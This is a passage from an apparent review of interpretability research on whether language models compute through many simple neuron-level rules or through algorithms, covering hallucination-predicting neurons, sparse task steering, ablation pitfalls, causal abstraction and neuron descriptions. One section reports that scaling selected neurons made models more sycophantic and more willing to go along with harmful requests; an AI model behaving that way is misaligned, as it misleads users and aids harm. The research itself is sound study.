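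ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the experiment left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the model stored the fact there, because the edit only has to add something that outweighs the old answer. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from rewriting knowledge neurons, which shows that those neurons can control the model's answer but not that they implement it.

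### Neurons that predict hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict when this will happen. They selected these "H-Neurons" in four steps:

1. Ask a model trivia questions, sample ten answers to each, and keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without declining to answer.
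2. Mark the tokens in each response that contain the answer itself.
3. Measure each neuron's contribution at those tokens, and separately at the others, as the length of the vector it writes divided by the length of the whole MLP block's output:
$$c_i=\frac{\lVert a_i v_i\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_j a_j v_j\big\rVert}.$$
4. Train a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of false responses, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero (an L1 penalty). The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

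They then tested the classifiers on new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets:

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
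| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, two in 100,000 means about nine neurons. They predict false answers to trivia questions moderately well but fail on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. In the other models, the selected neurons also predict false answers on all the new question sets. But random neurons also do better than the 50% expected from guessing on the trivia and biomedical questions, so some information about whether an answer is false is spread widely through these networks.

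To test whether the H-Neurons control behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They suspected that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply, so they measured how often the models accepted a false premise in a question, followed misleading information in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it (a form of sycophancy), or went along with harmful requests. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, sycophancy first increased and then declined.

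They don't describe a comparison in which they scaled random neurons, and tripling the activations of any neurons that are active on answers might make a model worse at noticing a false premise. The tests also don't measure how often a model gives false answers to ordinary questions, which is what the neurons were chosen to predict. Following the information in the prompt isn't clearly a fault either, since many users want that.

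### Two attempts to repeat the result

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a classifier is tested on the domain it was trained on, it scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right answer 78.3% of the time. When it is tested on another domain, this falls to 56.3%, where chance is 50%.

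The new domains differ in more than subject matter, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the good transfer from trivia to biomedical questions. They include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination, but mistaking a neutral sentence for a positive one is not much like inventing a fact. The classifiers may also have learned something about the form of the answers. If a model's mistakes on a yes/no task are mostly false "yes" answers, a detector for "yes" will predict mistakes there and may do worse than chance elsewhere. One classifier trained on code scored only 21% when tested on moral judgements.

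Their test of whether the neurons control wrong answers gave a clearer negative result. In three of the models, setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by even less. Neither change was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not wrong answers, so both results could be correct, but "hallucination neurons" would then be a misleading name.

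Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict false answers. In Gemma, eight or nine neurons ranked a false response above a true one 81% of the time on trivia and 97% on biomedical questions, though four neurons managed only 63% on a set of web questions. (Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted refusals as incorrect, so some of what these neurons detect may be a refusal.)

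Their results on control are weaker than they suggest:

| Share of correct answers | Normal | H-Neurons at zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| Medical Gemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues compared suppression with the normal model, not with suppressing random neurons, so their test doesn't support their claim that the effect is significant beyond the random baseline. On trivia, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered the score by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. If the chosen neurons caused hallucination, removing them should have made the models more accurate, but both models became slightly less accurate. Doubling them also lowered accuracy, which seems more like a general disturbance than control over truthfulness.

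The same study shows why the number of H-Neurons is so small. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on a few training examples. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier left out. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifier on resampled data, two of the resulting selections shared, on average, 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

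One neuron in 100,000 is therefore enough to predict a false answer, but more may take part in producing it, so this share can't support claim 3. A direct test would measure faithfulness and completeness, as Arora and colleagues did for the agreement circuit of about 200 neurons.

### Switching on a task with 64 units

The strongest evidence that a few units can control a model's behaviour comes from *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026). A model that sees ten English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word. Ernst and colleagues aimed to produce the same behaviour without the examples by changing as few units as possible.

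They call the units neurons, but in the main experiments these are not MLP neurons. Each is one coordinate of an attention head's output at the last token, before the model maps that output back into the running state. The method has three steps:

1. For each unit, compute the average difference $d_i$ between its activation with ten examples and without any.
2. Use gradients to estimate which units would raise the score of the right answer most if $d_i$ were added to them, and start with the top $n$.
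3. Repeatedly adjust the choice of units and their strengths $s_i$, so that replacing each activation $a_i$ with $a_i+s_i d_i$ gives the right answers on the training prompts.

They tested 12 tasks on words that the method had not used. In six, the model has to produce something absent from the prompt, such as a country's capital. In the other six it picks an item from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list. With 64 units, fewer than 0.1% of those available, the average accuracy was:

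| Model | Kind of task | No change | Steering vector at its best layer | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | produce | 2% | 57% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | pick | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 8B | produce | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 8B | pick | 3% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | produce | 1% | not tested | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | pick | 12% | not tested | 96% |

A steering vector is a single vector added to the running state. Accuracy here refers only to the first token of each answer. In many cases, between 4 and 32 units were enough. This is much better evidence of control than anything reported for the H-Neurons. Because the same additions work for many new inputs, they can't be supplying the answer to each one. They apparently set which task the model performs, and the rest of the network then finds the capital or the French word.

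But the units don't act independently. Of the 16 that looked most helpful for translation in a first estimate, some lowered the right answer's score when changed alone, and the best strength for one unit depended on the strength of another. Without the third step, 64 units reached only 53% to 72% on the tasks that require a new answer. If the units made independent contributions that added up, they would not need so much joint tuning.

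The results give little evidence about whether the model normally performs these tasks through the chosen units. With 64 or more units, Ernst and colleagues could also control the model effectively from a single layer a third of the way through the network, so the same behaviour can be triggered in several ways. To test whether the model normally uses the chosen units, one would give it its ten examples, hold those units at the values they take without examples, and see whether it still translates.

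The coordinates of a head's output also lack the special status that the function $g$ gives to MLP neurons. A set of 64 coordinates is a compact way to control a task, but it isn't evidence for claim 2.

Ernst and colleagues also used the method to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in free text, testing 500 concepts per model. This took more units. Intervening on about 1,000 worked as well as intervening on as many units as the running state has (2,304 or 3,584, depending on the model). Smaller sets did worse, though 64 units still performed about as well as some dense steering methods. The researchers also compared the 256-unit sets for 150 concepts that worked well in the larger model. Related concepts tended to have overlapping sets, but 81 units appeared in more than 80% of all the sets, across concepts ranging from grammatical patterns to informal speech. A good part of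 each set therefore seems to serve text generation in general rather than the specific concept.

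## What the interventions can and cannot show

The experiments described so far differ in which parts of a network they change, how they change them and what they measure. The table compares the main ones. Claim 1 is that many local rules together produce the behaviour, claim 2 is that each rule is stored in one neuron, and claim 3 is that a small share of the neurons is enough to produce the behaviour.

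| Task and study | Units | How chosen | Intervention | Measure | Control | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello moves (Singh and colleagues) | all neurons tied to one board pattern | decision trees fitted to activations | set to zero | score and probability of the legal move | same removal where another pattern makes the move legal | 1, partly 2 |
| Arithmetic, pruned circuit (Nikankin and colleagues) | 200 MLP neurons per late layer | activation patching | all others set to their mean | correct score divided by top score | everything ablated | 3 |
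| Arithmetic, knockout by prompt (same study) | neurons whose labels match the prompt | patching, then labels | set to zero | accuracy | neurons whose labels don't match | 1, partly 2 |
| Arithmetic in three formats (Naganna and colleagues) | neurons that the formats share | attribution and patching | all others set to their mean | faithfulness | random neurons | 3 |
| Addition by rotation (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | helix at a number's token | formula fitted to the states | replaced with the helix of another number | rise in the right answer's score | helix fitted to shuffled numbers | rival to 1 |
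| Months (Feucht and colleagues) | trained subspaces | distributed alignment search | swapped between questions | share of predicted answers | same swap after the adding layer | rival to 1 |
| Verb agreement (Arora and colleagues) | about 200 MLP neurons | RelP attribution | rest ablated, then circuit ablated | gap between two verb forms | circuits of learned features | 3 |
| Single facts (Dai and colleagues) | two to five MLP neurons | integrated gradients | set to zero or doubled | probability of the right answer | other highly active neurons | 3, weakly |
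| False answers (the H-Neurons study) | a few MLP neurons | sparse classifier | scaled by 0 to 3 | how often the model complies | random neurons, for prediction only | none directly |
| Switching tasks (Ernst and colleagues) | 64 attention-head coordinates | gradients, then joint tuning | moved towards their values with examples | accuracy on the first token | steering vector | none directly |

None of these experiments directly tests Claim 1, that the rules act independently. A direct test would require changing two rules separately, then both together, and checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

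### A high score without a right answer

To measure the faithfulness of their arithmetic circuit, Nikankin and colleagues divide the score of the correct answer by the highest score of any token. Suppose the circuit gives 158 a score of 19 and 168 a score of 20. The ratio is 0.95, although the circuit's answer is wrong. If the ratio with everything ablated is 0.5, then

$$F=\frac{0.95-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.90 .$$

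A circuit that lost this narrowly on every prompt would have a faithfulness of 0.90 and an accuracy of zero. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how many wrong answers are compatible with a real faithfulness score. With the same baseline and the same narrow losses, a circuit could reach 0.96 while getting 40% of its prompts wrong.

The ratio also changes when the same amount is added to every token's score, even though this leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. In the example, adding 80 to both scores turns 19/20 into 99/100. The correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer is −1 in both cases, so this difference is a better measure, especially alongside accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues report accuracy in their knockout experiments, which makes those results easier to interpret than the faithfulness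 of the pruned circuit.

The gap between two verbs in the agreement benchmark is less safe, because some third word may have a higher score than both.

### When either of two neurons is enough

Removing neurons one at a time can miss both of two neurons that are each enough for the answer 158:

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 158 |
| removed | active | 158 |
| active | removed | 158 |
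| removed | removed | something else |

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the assumption behind most interpretability experiments that something causes an event only if the event would not have happened without it. By that test, neither A nor B causes the answer. Mueller argues that such experiments will systematically miss causes wherever several similar ones are each sufficient.

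The example also shows why a small faithful circuit is limited evidence. Neuron A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and so is neuron B. Finding A shows that one neuron is enough, but not that the model relies on that neuron alone. The completeness test reveals that it doesn't, because the model performs just as well after A is removed. The agreement circuit passed this test, and the knockout by prompt is a similar check for arithmetic.

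Ablating one component can also change what another component does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. In the table above, by contrast, B does the same thing whether or not A is there. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so encourages a network to develop backups.

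McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token, as the last layer of Othello-GPT does with legal moves. This reduction can hide part of an ablation's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the late layers cancel half of the score that earlier layers give to 158. If the earlier layers give it 10, the final score is 5. Removing a neuron that contributes 4 leaves 6, which the late layers reduce to 3. The measured effect is therefore 2, half of what the neuron contributed.

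One can measure how later layers react to an ablation by running it twice, once with those layers held at their original activations and once with them free to respond. Detecting overlap between neurons requires removing them in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all. The 3,200 neurons in one of the arithmetic circuits form more than five million pairs. Researchers therefore have to choose groups based on a hypothesis about what the neurons do, such as the board patterns in Othello or the heuristic labels in arithmetic.

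Mueller describes a second way to miss causes, with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but his survival didn't depend on the boulder, since he would have been fine without it. Dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. In a network, an early neuron can likewise help determine what a later neuron does without visibly affecting the answer.

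Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M. The circuit contained a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller reran the search with this feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, it found features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that.

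The same change of target might fill the largest gap in the arithmetic studies. Neuron 12439 responds to differences between 150 and 180, but what supplies the difference is unknown. A direct way to find out would be to rank earlier neurons by their effect on this neuron instead of on the score of 158, but the list of relevant components grows quickly. Mueller's search also returned features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the sample texts more than how the model counts.

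### What to put in place of an activation

Zero and mean ablation can remove very different amounts of a neuron's activation. If the activation averages 5 over all sums and is 6 on a particular sum, setting it to zero removes 6, but setting it to the average removes only 1, the part specific to that sum.

Nikankin and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with averages to measure faithfulness and with zeros for the knockouts, so the two experiments don't remove the same thing. Zeroing also makes the control in the knockout by prompt less fair than it looks. Neurons whose labels match a prompt are likely to be more active on it than neurons whose labels don't, so zeroing them would probably change the running state more. That larger change could do more damage regardless of what the neurons represent. Choosing two sets whose removal changes the state by the same amount would rule this out.

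Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can produce a value that never occurs in normal use. If the activation is 0 for even numbers and 10 for odd ones, the average of 5 doesn't occur on any prompt, and the later layers weren't trained to handle it. Taking the activation from another prompt avoids this problem for a single neuron, although its combination with the rest of the network's activations may still be new. This method also brings in information from the other prompt. A patch from "21 + 17 =" removes support for the original answer, 158, and adds support for 38.

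These choices have a large effect on the results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two were the same. Besides the replacement value, the studies differed in whether they changed a component's output everywhere or only along one connection, and whether they did so at every token. Miller and colleagues then used several methods to test published circuits, including a much-studied one in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to details that seem insignificant.

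The direction of an intervention affects what it can show. Researchers can run the model on the original sentence and replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence about other people (noising). Or they can run it on the sentence about other people and restore only the circuit's original activations (denoising). In denoising, the restored components also send signals to parts of the network outside the circuit, which can then help produce the answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the circuit is enough by itself, even though both versions seem to test this.

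Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the type of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. A circuit that must produce "Mary" has a harder task than one that only has to choose between two names. It would therefore help to know whether the arithmetic and agreement circuits each remain faithful under ablation with zeros, with averages and with resampled activations.

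### Correct answers and random neurons

Nikankin and colleagues searched for their circuits only on prompts that the model answers correctly. This is a common way to keep the model's ordinary mistakes from obscuring the mechanism, but it discards some of the most informative cases, because a bag of heuristics and an exact algorithm can give the same correct answers and still make different mistakes.

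Selecting only prompts the model gets right may also make the rules look more reliable than they are. The model is more likely to get a prompt right when the rules happen to push strongly towards the right token, so their average contribution on the selected prompts will be higher than on sums in general.

A better procedure would find the circuit on correct answers and then test it on all prompts, scoring it by whether it gives the *model's* answer. If the full model wrongly answers a subtraction with 168, a faithful circuit should also answer 168. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J's wrong sums are often off by exactly 10, but they didn't test whether their circuit makes the same mistakes on the same prompts.

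Random neurons are a poor control, and not only for edited facts. A random draw of 100 neurons from the later half of Llama3-8B would include, on average, only one or two of the 3,200 in an arithmetic circuit. Almost any set chosen for its effect will therefore have a larger effect than a random set, even if the theory of what its neurons do is wrong.

A good control group consists of neurons that matter for the same task but should not affect the prediction being tested. The control patterns in the Othello study meet this standard, and the knockout by prompt comes close. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, the equivalent control would be neurons selected in the same way for the capital of another country.

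### Swapping the parts of a proposed mechanism

A knockout makes only a loose prediction, namely that performance should fall. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard because it requires a prediction of the exact output. It works as follows:

1. Write down the proposed mechanism as an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Specify which part of the network holds each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Replace the chosen part's activation in the base run with its activation from the source run.
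4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm, $b$ the base and $s$ the source. If the part $Z$ of the network holds the variable $V$, then for every pair of inputs

$$N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b).$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. Suppose a model adds numbers digit by digit and stores somewhere whether to carry a 1. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If we replace the base's stored carry with the source's, the model should answer 81.

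A bag of heuristics can be written down in the same way. Let $c_j(x)$ be 1 if the condition of rule $j$ holds for the prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $o_{j,w}$ be the amount by which the rule raises the score of token $w$. The bag then gives each token the score

$$S_w(x)=\sum_j c_j(x)\,o_{j,w},$$

and the variables to swap are the conditions $c_j$. Take the earlier example with three kinds of rule, for the range, the last digit and the remainder after division by 3. The base is "226 - 68 =" and the source is "240 - 87 =", whose answer is 153. Suppose one swaps only the last-digit neurons. The range rule still favours 150 to 180, the remainder rule still favours numbers that leave 2, and the last-digit rule now favours numbers ending in 3. The only number that satisfies all three is 173.

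This is a demanding prediction, because 173 is the answer to neither question. A result of 173 would also rule out answer-copying, which would produce 153. If the rules are independent, the swap should leave the range neurons' activations unchanged, and swapping two rules together should change the scores by the sum of the changes from swapping each one alone.

Passing this test would confirm only the last step, since the neurons might all read from one shared representation of the difference between 226 and 68. We could rule that out only if the written description of the heuristics also included how each condition follows from the two numbers, and if these earlier steps passed the test too.

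None of the experiments in the table does this for a bag of heuristics. The closest is the digit-group experiment by Baeumel and colleagues, in which swapping the units neurons between two additions produced the predicted number about half the time in Llama3-8B. Researchers have used swaps of this kind more often to test the rival accounts of addition than to test the bag of heuristics.

The strictest version of causal abstraction requires $Z$ to be a set of neurons, and only this version can support claim 2. Looser versions allow $Z$ to be any direction in the running state. Researchers usually find the direction by training, as Feucht and colleagues did with the months.

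### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to illustrate a problem created by the freedom to train directions. It starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and adds one neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

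Now swap activations along the diagonal between the two. Write the state as two coordinates, the first for the useless neuron (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") and the second for the verb. If the base is "man", the source is "woman" and both are singular, the states differ by $(2,0)$. With $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the patch adds

$$\big((2,0)\cdot u\big)\,u=(1,1)$$

to the base. The second coordinate has moved by 1 even though the two sentences didn't differ in it. If that is enough to turn the verb plural, the experiment will seem to show that the model chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender.

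Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, but the model need not connect the two. They prove that if the first direction separates the inputs clearly enough, some invertible linear map will make the false mechanism pass every swap. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

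They then produced the effect in real models. In Pythia 1B, they trained a swap that made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the carry in two-digit addition. They couldn't find it with ordinary rotations, but a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, produced swaps that changed the tens digit as predicted.

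Removing the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry barely affected the model's addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, but the geometry also cast doubt on the finding, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that controlled the answer. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

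This weakens the evidence from trained subspaces, including the months experiment, though that experiment had other support, such as the damage from zeroing 28 neurons. It matters less for swaps of individual MLP neurons. A neuron has a fixed input and a fixed output, so if swapping it lets gender change the verb, the model contains that connection, even if something else normally cancels it. However, neuron swaps may fail when a rule is spread over many neurons.

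### Mechanisms that hold for some inputs

A swap that works half the time could mean that the proposed mechanism is roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for half of them. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish these cases. They support causal abstraction and want to make it more informative. They test swaps in both directions between many pairs of inputs that the model answers correctly, then look for large groups of inputs in which nearly all pairs behave as predicted. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

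The first test of the procedure used a small GPT-2 model trained to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R". Swapping a layer that seemed to hold the final result gave the predicted output 78% of the time. The inputs that behaved as predicted were mainly those where "P and Q" was false, so the result depended only on R. The layer held R, and the proposed algorithm lacked a separate variable for "P and Q". Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula.

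In a second task, Gemma 2 2B had to answer a question about one of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs behaved as predicted, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. A rule that the model follows only near the ends of a list looks a lot like a heuristic, and an average over all positions would have hidden it.

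The third case is less convincing. A trained subspace in Llama 3.1 8B was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city, but swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time. The figure was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. But if both cities are English-speaking, the answer should stay the same, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. A high success rate within a group is good evidence for a mechanism only if the variable takes different values in that group.

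### What kind of evidence a claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also argue for stricter causal evidence in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest covers associations, such as a probe predicting the answer. The middle covers the average effects of interventions. The top covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without a certain neuron.

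In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Part of this gap comes from vocabulary, because they rated claims by their verbs. A statement that a neuron "encodes" a number could count as a causal claim even if the writers meant only that a probe can read the number. Joshi and colleagues therefore blame the field's unsettled terms more than its findings.

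They hold that patching cannot establish that a component is necessary, or that no other component would do. The second point is right and applies to every small circuit in the table. The first seems overstated for a neural network. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a neuron and see whether the answer changes, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is still an open question what to hold fixed in the run without the neuron, since the result depends on whether later layers are allowed to compensate.

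Their more useful idea is the equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. Knockouts alone can't distinguish a bag of independent rules from a set of neurons that all read one rotating representation, so the two explanations are in the same class. More knockouts of the same kind won't help, no matter how many neurons they cover. Distinguishing the explanations requires an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

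### Testing the description of a neuron

Researchers have tested neuron descriptions such as "answer between 150 and 180" in other settings. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL in plain English and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Only 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of those descriptions.

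To test descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, researchers wrote new sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large collection of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words that fit its description. One described as responding to days of the week, for instance, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Only 50% of the words that a neuron responded to fit its description. The F1-score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56. Among these neurons, the descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher did not do better on this test.

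The original scores were misleading because they came from just ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but the description says "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages would reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions imply by swapping activations between prompts. If a group of neurons represents years, then replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran similar tests with unit conversions, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept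 in the test sentences did much better, but it took hundreds of them. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted in any task.

That counts against claim 2 for GPT-2 XL, though perhaps not for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues could switch many answers from a capital to its state by scaling one neuron.

The heuristic labels in arithmetic avoid some of these problems. "Between 150 and 180" is much less vague than "words related to technology", and the matching procedure checks each label against every subtraction in the data, so it doesn't miss rare counterexamples. But the threshold for a label corresponds to an F1-score of 0.6, barely above the average that Huang and colleagues considered too unreliable to build on.

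Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the top neurons in Llama3-8B. But Joshi and colleagues cite later work, by Heap and colleagues in 2025, in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure. So to judge the 91% figure, we would also need to know how many neurons the same procedure could label outside the circuit, or in an untrained copy of the network.

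## When a collection of rules counts as an algorithm

Even with a complete and correct list of the rules in a network, researchers could disagree about whether the network runs an algorithm, because every computer program also consists of simple local operations. A set of rules can be both a bag of heuristics and a robust algorithm, depending on how the rules fit together, though Nikankin and colleagues treat the two as alternatives.

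### The broad hypothesis

The forum essay *The Heuristics Hypothesis* defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from its training data. Examples include a rule that strengthens the "dog" direction when the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both present, and a look-up that returns Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, a network generalises when it combines its heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. The essay adds, with less confidence, that learning enough heuristics and ways to combine them would be sufficient for artificial general intelligence.

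The essay's claim differs from the one researchers tested in arithmetic, where the heuristics are supposed to act independently. In the essay's version, one heuristic can use another's output, so a model that goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin fits the claim. Even search and planning fit, as long as heuristics carry them out.

The essay concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation. It therefore relies on the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics. It guesses that there may be between a thousand and a million of them in each forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token), and that language models could help sort them.

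The narrower claim could turn out to be false, but it doesn't follow from the definition. A logic gate is about as simple as a rule can be, yet someone with a list of a computer's billion gates and their connections would have little chance of working out that the computer was running a spreadsheet.

The hypothesis would be easier to test if it limited how heuristics may connect. For example, if each heuristic could read from at most five earlier ones, the verb-agreement circuit would exceed the limit, since it needed roughly 100 connections per neuron. A defender could reply that several neurons make up one heuristic, so the hypothesis would also have to define what counts as one. The essay sets no such limits, but it warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex data structures, so researchers will tend to find them whether or not they fully explain the model.

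### An adder made of local checks

Column addition goes from right to left because each column needs the carry from the one before. A carry-lookahead adder, a standard circuit in computer hardware, works out all the carries at once. Take the binary sum 011 + 001, which is 3 + 1. Call the digits of the two numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$, counting positions from the right and starting at 0. The circuit first makes two checks in every column:

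$$g_i=a_i\ \text{AND}\ b_i,\qquad p_i=a_i\ \text{XOR}\ b_i .$$

The value $g_i$ is 1 if both digits are 1, so that the column produces a carry by itself. The value $p_i$ is 1 if exactly one digit is 1, so that the column passes on any carry it receives. The carries into the next positions are then

$$c_1=g_0,\qquad c_2=g_1\ \text{OR}\ (p_1\ \text{AND}\ g_0),$$
$$c_3=g_2\ \text{OR}\ (p_2\ \text{AND}\ g_1)\ \text{OR}\ (p_2\ \text{AND}\ p_1\ \text{AND}\ g_0).$$

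Each digit of the answer is $p_i$ XOR $c_i$, with $c_0=0$:

| Position | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | $g_i$ | $p_i$ | Carry in | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 100, or 4, although no single gate performed the addition. The gate that computes $p_1$ AND $g_0$, for example, is active on eight of the 64 pairs of three-digit binary numbers, those where one number leaves remainder 1 and the other remainder 3 when divided by 4. A researcher who plotted its activity would probably call it a remainder heuristic.

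Knocking out the gate would support that label. With the gate permanently off, the circuit gets exactly those eight sums wrong (3 + 1 becomes 0) and the other 56 right. Nikankin and colleagues saw a similar but less clear-cut pattern when they removed neurons by label. Since this circuit runs an exact algorithm, finding that a knockout damages only the matching prompts is not evidence that there is no algorithm.

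If gates can take any number of inputs, the adder needs more gates for longer numbers but not more layers. A transformer's fixed depth therefore doesn't by itself force it to add with approximate rules.

But a circuit for three digits can't add numbers with four. Each length needs its own circuit, and in principle these circuits could have nothing in common, or could simply store every answer. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can write out the circuit for any length. For the adder, that program only needs the two column checks, the rule for the answer's digits, and one formula for the carries:

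$$c_i=\operatorname{OR}_{j<i}\big(g_j\ \text{AND}\ p_{j+1}\ \text{AND}\dots\text{AND}\ p_{i-1}\big).$$

The gates are an algorithm because they follow a general formula, in which a carry arrives at position $i$ if some earlier column produced one and every column in between passed it on.

The adder suggests four signs that a set of rules is an algorithm:

- A short description generates all the rules.
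- The rules give correct results on inputs outside the range seen in training.
- The errors don't simply follow the gaps between the rules.
- Later steps reuse intermediate results.

### A short description

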